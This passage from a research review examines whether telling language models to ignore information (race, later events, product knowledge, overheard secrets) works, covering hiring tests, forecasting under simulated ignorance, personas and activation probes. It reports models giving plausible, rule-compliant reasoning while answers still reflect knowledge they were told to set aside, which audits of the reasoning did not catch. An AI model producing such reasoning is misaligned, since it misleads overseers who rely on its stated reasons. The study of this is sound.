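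In the simple version, the prompt contained little besides the résumé, and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, for the seven models that answered both kinds of prompt with a plain yes or no. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four texts.

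| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt with details about Meta | Same details, "Illegal to discriminate" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Women also did better than men, though usually by a smaller margin. The last four models are fairly small and have public weights, but the three commercial models did no better as a group.

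The "Illegal to discriminate" text explicitly rules out favoritism toward disadvantaged groups, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still interviewed Black candidates 10.8 points more often when given it. None of the four texts worked best for every model. The short legal reminder left GPT-4o with its smallest gap, 1.3 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 with its largest, 11.3 points. Each interview rate is based on only about 220 to 240 decisions, so chance may explain differences of a few points, but probably not one as large as 11.3.

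Meta's careers page talks about hiring people from all backgrounds, which could have led the models to favor some groups. Karvonen and Marks deleted all such passages for the three commercial models, and the gaps stayed about the same size. They also found gaps in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and the software company Palantir.

Another explanation is that the simple prompt could not reveal much bias. With it, Gemma-2 27B accepted 95 percent of candidates and Mistral accepted 87 percent. A model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to accept one group more often, even if its underlying scores favor that group. When the prompt included the details about Meta, Mistral's acceptance rate fell to 40 percent and Gemma-3 12B's fell from 86 to 54 percent, and these two models had the largest gaps between groups. Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B, whose acceptance rates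 fell least, had the smallest gaps.

The instructions may therefore have been less effective in the simple setting than they seemed. Tamkin and colleagues analyzed logits partly to avoid this problem, so it does not explain why the instructions worked in their study. The distinction matters little to an employer, because real hiring is selective and close calls are common.

Asking the model to write a sentence or two of reasoning first gave a similar pattern. With this reasoning and the details about Meta, the average racial gaps for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were between 0 and 4 points. When Karvonen and Marks added that the company wanted only candidates in about the top 10 percent, the gaps rose to between 5 and 8 points. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In Young and Matthews's test on emergency patients, reasoning step by step made four of five models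 give the man and the woman in a pair different ratings more often.

Gaps in interview rates also remained under the instructions when the résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks anonymized the résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly white ones, Georgetown and Emory. When the prompt included the details about Meta, both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B chose to interview the supposed alumni of the Black colleges more often than those of the other two, by about 8 points on average. A college can also signal things other than race, such as prestige, but editing the activations that represent race shrank the gap in a later experiment, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

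These experiments show that the instructions don't remove the gaps. But every prompt included one of the four texts, so the gaps might have been much larger without any instruction. The experiments therefore can't distinguish an instruction that works imperfectly from one that doesn't work at all, a distinction Sklansky drew for instructions to jurors.

### Hiring tests from 2026

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with and without an instruction, written in Japanese, to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender" and not to infer gender from the name. They had five models rate candidates for jobs in Japan from 1 to 10, using 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format and 12 pairs of male and female first names. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the more recent models in this literature, and the older GPT-4o.

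Without the instruction, women scored 0.162 points higher than men with the same résumé. With it, the gap was 0.137 points, which was not a statistically significant change. Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction failed. Removing the name closed almost the entire gap in the four models they could test that way.

Their data are also compatible with the instruction modestly reducing the gap. The confidence interval for its effect runs from a reduction of 0.068 points, about 40 percent of the original gap, to a small increase. The gap, measured relative to how much it varied from case to case, shrank by roughly a quarter for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and by almost half for DeepSeek-V3. It grew for Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown no clear preference before. A reduction of this size would be close to what Huijzer and Chen found when only a name signaled the person's background,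 but it would still leave more than half of the gap the model was told to eliminate.

The gap was small to begin with, about a sixth of a point on a ten-point scale. But a gap that small can decide who gets an interview if many candidates have nearly the same score and the employer interviews those at the top.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that neither of two changes to the prompt consistently reduced gender bias. One change asked the model for its reasons, and the other told it to uphold the company's values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither told the model to ignore gender, and the paper, which grew out of a 2024 thesis, tested models from that period, such as LLaMA 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The result is therefore limited evidence against telling a model to ignore gender.

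They also measure bias in an unusual way. For each pair of genders, they calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if gender made no difference, and define bias as the average of 1 − p. This score reflects how strong the evidence for a gap is, not how large the gap is. With thousands of answers per comparison, even a small gap can have a p-value near 0 and a bias score near 1, so a prompt that halved the gap might barely change the score.

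They also found a large side effect of asking for reasons, which made the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone, depending on the names and the rest of the prompt. Most of the models were more willing to hire women but offered them lower pay, so an instruction to stop favoring women might reduce the gap in hiring and widen the one in pay.

*RupeeBias* (2026) reports the most favorable of these recent results. It tested economic guidance for people in India, including salary estimates. Adding the line "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" usually reduced the differences between demographic groups. The effect was modest for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already had little bias. The line increased GLM 5.1's bias, both in the main test and with prompts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Like the appeal to company values, this line is a general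 request for fairness and does not name anything to ignore.

None of these 2026 studies found an instruction that reliably closed the gap in every model. None of them tested the strongest models of late 2026, so we can't tell from them how well those models follow such instructions. Models have not improved steadily so far. Claude 2.0 came close to equal treatment in 2023, but the much newer models that Karvonen and Marks tested did not when the prompts were made more realistic.

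A bank or an employer therefore has to test an instruction on its own model, with its own prompts and at its own acceptance rate. An instruction that works on short descriptions of applicants may not work on long application files, and the bank or employer has to test again when it switches to a newer model.

### Irrelevant numbers and the order of answers

Race and gender are unusual features because developers train models specifically to handle them. An anchor, by comparison, is an irrelevant number that pulls an estimate toward itself. If a prompt mentions that the previous applicant asked for $90,000, a model may suggest a larger loan for the next applicant. The direction of this effect is known in advance, so a model that tries to correct for it only has to judge its size.

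Even so, no remedy has removed the effect. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compared several and found that all of them left some anchoring, though reasoning before the answer helped most. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that giving models more room to reason did not reduce anchoring, and that the reasoning version was not less biased in any of the model families tested.

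Asking the model to restate the anchor before answering did seem to help. This modestly reduced anchoring on all five test questions, though it increased it for DeepSeek-V3. The result could easily be luck, because all five questions would move in the same direction about one time in sixteen even if the request had no effect.

Restating a number is almost the opposite of ignoring it. If restating does help, it may be because the model must first identify whose number it is, such as the previous applicant's, before producing its own estimate. Comparing "restate this number" with "ignore this number" on a few hundred questions would take little compute and would show whether drawing attention to a feature can work better than telling the model to disregard it.

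The order in which a prompt presents two options can also influence a model's choice, and a user can address this without relying on an instruction. Christian and Mazor ran every dispute twice, once with the user's account first and once with it second, and averaged the scores. This cancels any constant preference for the first or second position, but it doubles the number of runs.

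## Telling a model to act as if it did not know something

A bank that wants to know how an applicant's race affects a model's decision can delete the race from the application and run the model again. It can't get the same blinded baseline for something the model learned in training, because it can't remove that knowledge from the model's weights. Suppose the bank tests a model on loan applications from 2019, because it already knows which of those borrowers repaid. The model was trained on text about the 2020 pandemic, so the bank tells it to decide as if it were still 2019.

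Researchers who study such instructions need a substitute for that baseline, such as events after the model's training or products that don't exist.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Developers often test a model's forecasting on past events, because waiting for future ones can take years. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* whether such tests work when the model may already know the outcome. They use "simulated ignorance" for cases where a model has to act as if it did not know an outcome, and "true ignorance" for cases where the outcome came after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

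Nine models had to forecast the answers to 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, as if they knew nothing from after January 1, 2023. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. The outcomes of 201 questions came before all nine models' knowledge cutoffs, and the outcomes of the other 276 came after all of them.

Each forecast was a probability p, which Li and colleagues graded with the Brier score:

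B = (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The gap between simulated and true ignorance is then:

gap = (average B on questions the model cannot know) − (average B on questions it may know)

If the instruction worked perfectly and the two sets of questions were equally hard, the gap would be about zero. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap the models had without it. It closed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because so much of the training text covers them.

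The remaining gap was 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three trained to reason at length. When all nine had to reason step by step before answering, the gaps were 0.067 and 0.097. An automated audit of the written reasoning found no reference to later events in 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' texts and 98.2 percent of the others'.

There were exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 at 100 percent, citing ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that it was supposed not to know about. Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecast for the ceasefire in Ukraine was more typical. It put the probability at 4 percent based on how rarely wars end within a year, as a careful forecaster who did not know the outcome might have done.

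Li and colleagues argue that training models to reason teaches them to write compliant explanations for answers they remember. Their results fit this, but the reasoning group had only three models, and they may have remembered more about past events. That would give them more to suppress, which could explain the difference between the two groups more simply.

### Whether the later questions were harder

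The gap could also arise because the later questions were harder to forecast. To check, Li and colleagues looked at the forecasts that people on Metaculus made in the first two weeks after each question opened. Their Brier scores were 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. Li and colleagues compare this with a difference of 0.13 for the models. That figure seems to be for models without the instruction, because the gap with the instruction averaged about 0.07. Even the smaller gap is about six times the human difference.

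The human scores do not account for how far ahead the model had to forecast. The pretended date was the same for every question, so a model that obeyed perfectly would be forecasting at most 16 months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones. Distant events are usually harder to forecast, so even that model might do worse on the later questions. The people on Metaculus did not have this problem because they could use everything known when each question opened.

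Comparing two models on the same questions avoids both problems. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's around the end of that year, so only DeepSeek's could include the outcomes of questions settled in the last three months of 2024. On those questions DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose outcomes neither model's training data could include, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 0.21, so DeepSeek was not the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also got sharply worse at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

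This is good evidence that the models used outcomes they were told to ignore, although it comes from only two of the nine models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may run a few months past its stated cutoff. But if GPT-5.1 knew some of the outcomes from late 2024, the comparison would understate the effect. The 48 percent figure is less certain, because it depends on the two sets of questions being equally hard at the pretended date.

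### The same figures under two dates

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, built counterfactual pairs for this kind of instruction. They gave three models with public weights the current US interest rate, inflation and economic growth, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the figures their real date, such as November 2008, and the other dated the same figures February 2030. In both versions, they set a cutoff three years before the real date and told the model to use no later knowledge except the figures themselves. A model that obeyed should give similar forecasts for both versions.

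Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts per version for each of 80 quarters from 2005 to 2025. All three models gave different forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth under the two dates, with especially large differences around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

In November 2008 the interest rate was 1 percent, inflation was 3.7 percent and growth was 0.8 percent. When DeepSeek-V3.1 saw these figures with their real date, it usually concluded that the economy was in or near a recession. It repeatedly argued that such a low interest rate made a downturn a bigger danger than inflation. That argument is sensible and mentions nothing that happened later. But when the same figures were dated 2030, the model treated inflation as the bigger danger. Someone who read only one of the explanations could not have noticed the leak.

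The models might react to dates for other reasons, so Eliseev and Seleznev moved the fake date through the years up to 2035, with a cutoff so late that the models had nothing to suppress. The forecasts changed somewhat, and one model's growth forecasts varied with the season, but most changes were much smaller than those between the real and fake dates. The experiment does not show how much the instruction helped, because every prompt contained it.

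### What a successful pretense shows

Telling a model to pretend that its knowledge ends at an earlier date works better when the question asks directly about the fact it should ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that this succeeded 82.5 percent of the time on questions such as who the US president is, and 70 percent of the time when a model had to give an older meaning of a word. It succeeded only 19.2 percent of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For instance, a model told to pretend that its knowledge ends in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, even though its training data includes their postponement to 2021 because of the pandemic.

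Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50 percent, compared with about 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3. This seems to conflict with what Li and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. The Olympics question offered two answers, and a model succeeded if the instruction made it switch from its usual one. A model that remembers the Games were held in 2021 can identify that as the answer to avoid and pick the other, but this doesn't work when it has to give a probability, because it must then work out how uncertain it would have been.

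Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested different wordings. They took 900 historical events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly, told it to pretend its knowledge stopped at a cutoff no later than the year of the event, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The right answer was "no". The model got 72.0 percent right with a plain instruction, and 89.5 percent when it first had to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. Restating an irrelevant number also seemed to help a little in the anchoring tests.

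A general instruction to reason can make the model do worse. On indirect questions like the one about the Olympics, "Let's think step by step" lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5 to 25.1 percent, while having it restate the cutoff raised the rate to 64.6 percent. Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning leads the model to bring up facts from after the cutoff.

To say correctly that an event has not happened yet, a model may have to recall the year it happened and compare that year with the cutoff. If so, it uses its knowledge of the event to answer as if it had none. A high success rate on such questions shows that a model can imitate an earlier model. That is enough for a historical game, but not for the bank, which wants to know how its model would have judged loans in 2019.

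In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove that, without further assumptions, no set of answers a model gives when told to ignore what came later can show what it would have forecast had its training stopped earlier. If the model forecasts badly, it may have set the outcome aside, or it may remember the outcome and be imitating a worse forecaster. Good forecasts may come from skill or from memory.

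In their own test, the instruction had no visible effect. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5 percent in a given quarter. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent of the time for later ones. For the few quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40 percent of the time.

The proof applies to what one can learn from the answers alone. Li and colleagues learn more by comparing GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek and assuming that the two models would have scored about the same on the questions from late 2024 if neither had known the outcomes. That assumption is reasonable for an average over many questions, but it doesn't show which individual forecasts relied on memory.

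### Personas who have never heard of a product

Some companies use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person, called a persona, and have the model answer as that person would. If the persona has never heard of a product, the model's information about it should not affect the rating. Ratings have no correct answer, so a Brier score cannot detect a leak of that information.

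Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* by inventing a twin for each real item. The twin of psyllium husk, a fiber supplement, was "Psyllyer humb". The same persona rated both, and the measure was the real item's rating minus its twin's. If the two names are equally suggestive, this subtraction should cancel out the effects of the persona's general attitude and the sound of the name.

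The 178 real items were obscure supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organizations. Public sources showed something favorable about 88 and something unfavorable about the other 90. Lee and colleagues started with 1,158 candidate twins and discarded 697 because at least one model in the study claimed to recognize them.

The researchers tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The prompt described a person who knew little about the field and had never heard of the item. When the researchers asked two of the models whether this person knew a real item, neither answered yes in any of its 96 answers.

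In the ratings, however, favorable real items scored 0.32 points higher than their twins on a scale from 1 to 7, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.41. The difference appeared in all five models, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins. An expert persona allowed to use the model's knowledge rated favorable items at least 2.8 points above unfavorable ones, so most of the model's knowledge did not affect the ratings of the ignorant personas. But a difference of 0.32 points could still decide a survey that compares two similar products.

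For unfavorable items the average difference was only 0.08 points, which is compatible with no effect, but this average combined two opposite patterns. In domains where the question asked about the known problem, such as how safe a household chemical is, real items scored 0.36 points below their twins. In domains where the question was less direct, such as how likely the persona was to buy from a company with a bad record, real items scored 0.44 points above their twins.

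Lee and colleagues suggest that two things leak, what the model knows about the item's record and the mere fact that the item is familiar. If familiarity raises both kinds of item equally, and the record moves them by equal amounts in opposite directions, one can separate the two:

familiarity = (favorable difference + unfavorable difference) / 2

record = (favorable difference − unfavorable difference) / 2

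For household chemicals, the two differences were +0.285 and −0.565, which gives −0.14 for familiarity and +0.43 for the record. For brands, they were +0.505 and +0.631, which gives +0.57 and −0.06. On this reading, ratings of chemicals reflected their actual hazards, while ratings of brands mostly reflected whether the company was familiar. However, equal effects is a strong assumption, and Lee and colleagues divided the questions this way only after seeing that the overall average was near zero.

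The twins are the weakest part of the study. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to Psyllyer humb, because "husk" is an ordinary word for part of a plant. The number of tokens in a name distinguished real items from invented ones about 60 percent of the time with OpenAI's tokenizer and 65 percent with Gemini's, where guessing would give 50. Lee and colleagues had aimed for less than 60. The invented names also gave clues about the items they imitated. Without a persona, the models rated the twins of favorable items 0.79 points higher than the twins of unfavorable ones.

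Some of the 0.32 points may therefore come from reasonable guesses based on the name, which a person who didn't know the item could also make. Ratings of the names from such people would show how much of the difference is a leak, but Lee and colleagues did not collect any.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) did compare models with people. It asked six models to take reading tests as a typical Norwegian fifth grader, and told them that the student might not always answer correctly. Real pupils in grades four to six got 69 percent of the answers right, while the models got between 96 and 99 percent. The test concerns reading skill more than knowledge, and the prompt left the models to work out which mistakes a fifth grader would make.

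### Characters who cannot hear or understand

The information a model should ignore can also be in the prompt. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studied models that speak for characters in games. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model plays a character who overhears them but knows no Spanish, and a companion asks what they said. The prompt contains the Spanish sentence, which the model can translate, and a record of what the character can hear and which languages they speak.

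Each scene has a twin that is identical except that the speakers name a different object and place. Zhang counts how often replies mention each version's facts:

net use = (share of replies with a fact from their own scene) − (share with a fact from the twin scene)

Net use is the percentage of replies that reveal the scene's own secret minus the percentage that name the twin's. A character who only guesses will name each equally often, so guesses cancel out. If every reply reveals the scene's own secret and none names the twin's, net use is 100 percentage points.

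Across 11 open-weight models, net use of the hidden fact was 66.7 points when the speech was in a language the character did not know and 72.2 points when it was in English but the record marked it as inaudible. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3 percent of replies contained the hidden fact.

Most models understood the character's limits. When Zhang asked them separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87 percent of scenes. Net use in the scenes they got right was 68.4 points. With inaudible speech, nine models were as accurate, while Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misread the record. Some replies acknowledged the limit but still revealed some of the speech. One character said "I can't understand a word they're saying" and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though."

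These prompts described what the character could perceive, which is less explicit than telling the model to ignore something. Telling the model that the character does not speak the language lowered net use by 33 points. Zhang also tried a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. On questions about what was said, the rule lowered net use by about 20 points, from 82 for foreign speech and from 87 for inaudible speech. It also made characters 9 points less likely to repeat things they were allowed to know.

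Hidden facts affected actions as well. When four models had to choose where a character would search, changing the hidden location shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points, depending on why the character could not know it.

Zhang suspects that the habit comes from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes what the characters fail to notice. When the models wrote the character's line as the author of the scene, they leaked almost as much as when they played the character. This result fits Zhang's explanation but doesn't establish it, since the same thing would happen if the models simply used whatever was in the prompt.

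Commercial models did far better. In the main conditions, net use was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, 5.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5, and 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five still repeated information the character was allowed to know in about 99 percent of cases, so they were not simply withholding everything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with net use of 26 points when the record only listed the character's languages and 36 points when it marked the speech as not understood.

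More reasoning lowered Sonnet's net use of inaudible speech from 26 points to 3. It made little difference for most of the open-weight models, although Qwen3.8-27B's net use fell from 73 points to 18.

### When the format changes

Zhang ran two sets of scenes with different prompts. Gemma-4-31B's net use of inaudible speech was 51 percentage points in the first set but no more than 4 in the second. To find out why, Zhang replaced four features of the second set's prompts with those from the first: the general instructions, the description of the character, the layout of the scene record, and the companion's question. The table gives net use in percentage points.

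| Model | Original prompt | Most harmful single change tested | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 96 (layout) | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 72 (character) | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 15 (character) | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 21 |

The rows for Gemma and Qwen come from a repeat on 96 new scenes, where these single changes had even larger effects than in the original test. The other four commercial models stayed at or below 1 point when all four features changed.

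Every version told the model that the character could not hear the speech. For Gemma, that statement had nearly complete effect or almost none, depending on how the record was organized. For Qwen, the effect depended on how the character was described, and for two other models it depended on the question. A developer therefore cannot tell in advance which detail will matter.

Including the earlier conversation in the prompt may also make a model more likely to show knowledge it is supposed to lack. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied models that play young pupils so that teachers can practice. They collected moments when a simulated pupil showed such knowledge, then put the teacher's last question to several models. GPT-5.3-chat repeated the error in 62 percent of the subtraction cases when given only the question, and in 70 to 90 percent when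 also given the preceding conversation, depending on how the prompt presented the conversation.

The way the cases were selected exaggerates this contrast. All of them had gone wrong during a conversation, so they were more likely to go wrong again in a conversation than in a format that wasn't used to select them. Xu and colleagues also found that more capable models generally made fewer of these errors, but that more reasoning slightly increased them in conversations.

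### Knowledge in the weights and information in the prompt

The secret in Zhang's scenes appears at a definite place in the prompt and is labeled as something the character cannot know, whereas knowledge from training has no such place or label. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* suggests that telling a model to pretend it has an earlier knowledge cutoff may fail partly because much of the training text is undated, so the model may be unable to identify which of its knowledge is too recent. That knowledge can also affect a judgment without the model recalling any particular fact. A model trained on text about the pandemic may rate a restaurant's 2019 loan application as risky because it has learned to associate restaurants with failure.

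The kind of answer required may matter as much as where the information is. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the model can correctly reply "I don't speak Spanish" without working out what it would have said otherwise. A forecaster can't avoid the question this way and must give the probability it would have given without knowing the outcome.

When a loan application states the applicant's race, the task is easier in one way, because the information to ignore is right there in the prompt. It is harder in another, because the model has to produce the decision it would have made without that information. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender, its scores moved away from its blinded baseline, which suggests that having the information in the prompt is not enough to make the task easy.

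None of these studies separates the two factors, because the studies use different models and tasks. A researcher could separate them by asking a model about events after its training cutoff. The model would first forecast without the outcome, which gives a blinded baseline, and then forecast again with the outcome in the prompt and an instruction to ignore it. The difference between the two forecasts would show how well the model disregards information in its prompt when it has to give a probability. Comparing that difference with the effect of outcomes the model learned in training would show how much it matters whether the information is in the prompt or was learned in training.

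The strongest models succeeded in Zhang's scenes, which shows that a language model can read a fact, understand it, and keep it out of what a character says. Four of the six commercial models also succeeded when the format changed. Putting the secret in the prompt therefore does not inevitably cause the failures seen in the open-weight models, although leaving it out was more reliable.

It does not show that the fact had no influence on those models. Net use counts only replies that name the hidden object or place, and a secret could influence a character who doesn't name it. Zhang tested only open-weight models on where characters search. The commercial models were asked only what was said, in short scenes with one secret each. In Lee and colleagues' study, two commercial models' replies never acknowledged knowing an item, but their ratings were higher for favorable items than for their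 twins.

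## What happens inside a model told not to use a concept

Lee and colleagues could see that a product's reputation affected their models' ratings, but not what the models represented while rating. Researchers with access to a model's activations can check whether it still represents a concept after being told to leave it out. Many of them draw on a 1987 psychology experiment, which found that trying not to think of a white bear can make people think of it more often. If language models worked the same way, telling a bank's model to ignore an applicant's race might give race more influence.

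### How a forbidden word enters the activations

Suppose the prompt is "Describe an arctic environment. Do not mention white bear." Before the first layer, the activations for "bear" depend only on that word, so they are the same whether the prompt forbids white bears or asks for them. In later layers, they also include information from "white" and "do not mention", and the model uses them as it writes its answer. The model therefore has to represent the concept to some degree before it can avoid it, and the instruction can only affect the processing that follows.

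In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) traced these later steps in the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered 2,500 questions with obvious one-word answers, such as the capital of France, once normally and once with an instruction not to use that word. To see which word was most probable partway through, Rana converted the activations after each layer into probabilities as if they came from the last layer.

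The obvious word had almost no probability until the last six layers. Its probability then rose whether or not the model went on to obey, but when the model obeyed, it fell again in about the last two layers. On questions where the model was nearly certain to use the word without the instruction, the instruction lowered the word's average probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model obeyed, and only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it did not. Sorting the questions by whether the model obeyed guarantees some difference between the two groups at the end, but it doesn't explain why the difference appears so late.

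Rana also replaced the activations at the answer position with those from the run without the instruction. In the tested cases where the model had obeyed, the instruction had lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.38. Replacing the activations after any of the first 18 layers restored almost none of that probability, because later layers could still draw on the instruction's words. Replacing them after the second-to-last layer restored 0.24, so most of the suppression seems to happen in the last few layers.

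In about a sixth of the questions, the instruction made the word more probable instead of less. The increase could be large for words that were unlikely without it. In 1,004 questions, the word started with a probability below 0.2. The model used the word anyway in 62 of these, and in those 62 the instruction had raised its probability by 0.41 on average.

### Reading a concept with a linear probe

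Rana's method reads what the model is about to say. A concept can also be present in the activations when the model is not about to name it, and researchers often look for it with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Researchers adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for sentences about white bears and close to 0 for similar sentences that leave them out. The weights then form a concept direction, and the score for a new text depends on how far its activations lie along that direction. A score of 0.8 means the probe classifies the text as involving white bears with some confidence.

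Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B for 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears. On examples they had held back from training, the probes were right about 80 percent of the time. Each prompt asked for a description, such as one of an arctic environment, and treated the concept in one of these ways:

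- Absent: nothing is added.
- Requested: "Include white bear in the description."
- Forbidden by name: "Do not mention white bear."
- Forbidden by description: "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions."
- Unrelated: "Do not mention flowers."

The researchers also had to choose which tokens' activations to read. The table gives average probe scores for three choices, each at the layer where forbidding the concept by name raised the score most.

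| Tokens read | Layer | Absent | Forbidden by name | Forbidden by description | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those associated with the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Last token only | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Telling the model not to mention the concept barely weakened it at the tokens where the prompt named it. The probe unsurprisingly detects "white bear" in the words "white bear", but its scores there still show the effect of "do not mention". Before the first layer, the average score was 0.80 whether the prompt forbade the concept or requested it. From layer 8 on, it was 0.02 to 0.07 lower when the prompt forbade the concept.

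The score averaged over all tokens, including the concept's name, stayed high through nearly all the layers. At the last token, however, the score for forbidden concepts peaked in the first four layers and then faded, while the score for requested concepts stayed raised through the middle and later layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model represents the concept while it processes the instruction, and that later layers weaken that representation as the model prepares an answer that complies.

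At the last token, the peak is 0.67 for forbidden concepts and 0.37 for requested ones, but this gap may not show a strong white bear effect because the prompts end differently. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept's name, while the request continues with "in the description", so its last token is further from the name. A fair comparison would give both prompts the same ending.

Across most layers and choices of tokens, the scores were highest for requested concepts, somewhat lower for forbidden ones and far lower for absent ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that forbidding a concept leaves it readable but does not generally make it stronger than requesting it does.

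### Forbidding a concept without naming it

A forbidden concept might be readable only because the prompt contains its name. The prompts that forbid a concept by description test this, and the probes still detected it. In a repeat with three models, which averaged over all tokens and layers, the scores were:

| Model | Absent | Forbidden by description | Requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
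| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

So the probes were not just recognizing a particular word, but any reader could still work out that "a large white mammal living in the Arctic" means a white bear. None of the prompts used the same description without forbidding it, so the scores don't show whether the prohibition strengthened the concept, weakened it or made no difference. They do show that describing a concept instead of naming it doesn't keep it out of the activations.

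### Attention and traces in the output

Each layer contains attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. On average, the heads gave the concept's tokens about 1.0 percent of their attention when the prompt forbade the concept and 1.2 percent when it requested it. One might expect the forbidden concept to get more attention if the model had to keep checking its answer against it.

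Some heads did the opposite, including one in layer 14 that gave the concept's tokens 6.8 percentage points more attention when the prompt forbade the concept. It may help enforce prohibitions, or it may be responding to the different wording and word order. It also stood out in a comparison with unrelated prohibitions, which makes it a better candidate for enforcing them, but that comparison had only seven pairs of prompts.

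Ramnauth and Scassellati also checked whether forbidden concepts influenced what the model wrote. When told not to mention self-harm, for instance, it often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. They scored how close each output's meaning was to the concept. Forbidding a concept by name raised this score by 0.012 compared with leaving it out of the prompt, while requesting it raised the score by 0.120.

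Even the small increase may have little to do with the forbidden concept. Outputs were more similar to white bears when the prompt forbade flowers than when it forbade white bears, and the difference was about as large as the supposed leak. Any prohibition might change the model's style in a way that raises the similarity score.

The researchers also excluded outputs that named the concept when the prompt had forbidden it, but kept such outputs when the prompt had not. This exclusion lowers the score for forbidden concepts, so the leak could be larger than it appears. It also explains why the reported rate of naming a forbidden concept was zero. The exclusion left 375 of 408 outputs, so the model probably broke the rule about 8 percent of the time. When the prompt didn't mention the concept at all, the model named it in 10 percent of outputs, so the instruction may have barely reduced how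 often the model named the concept.

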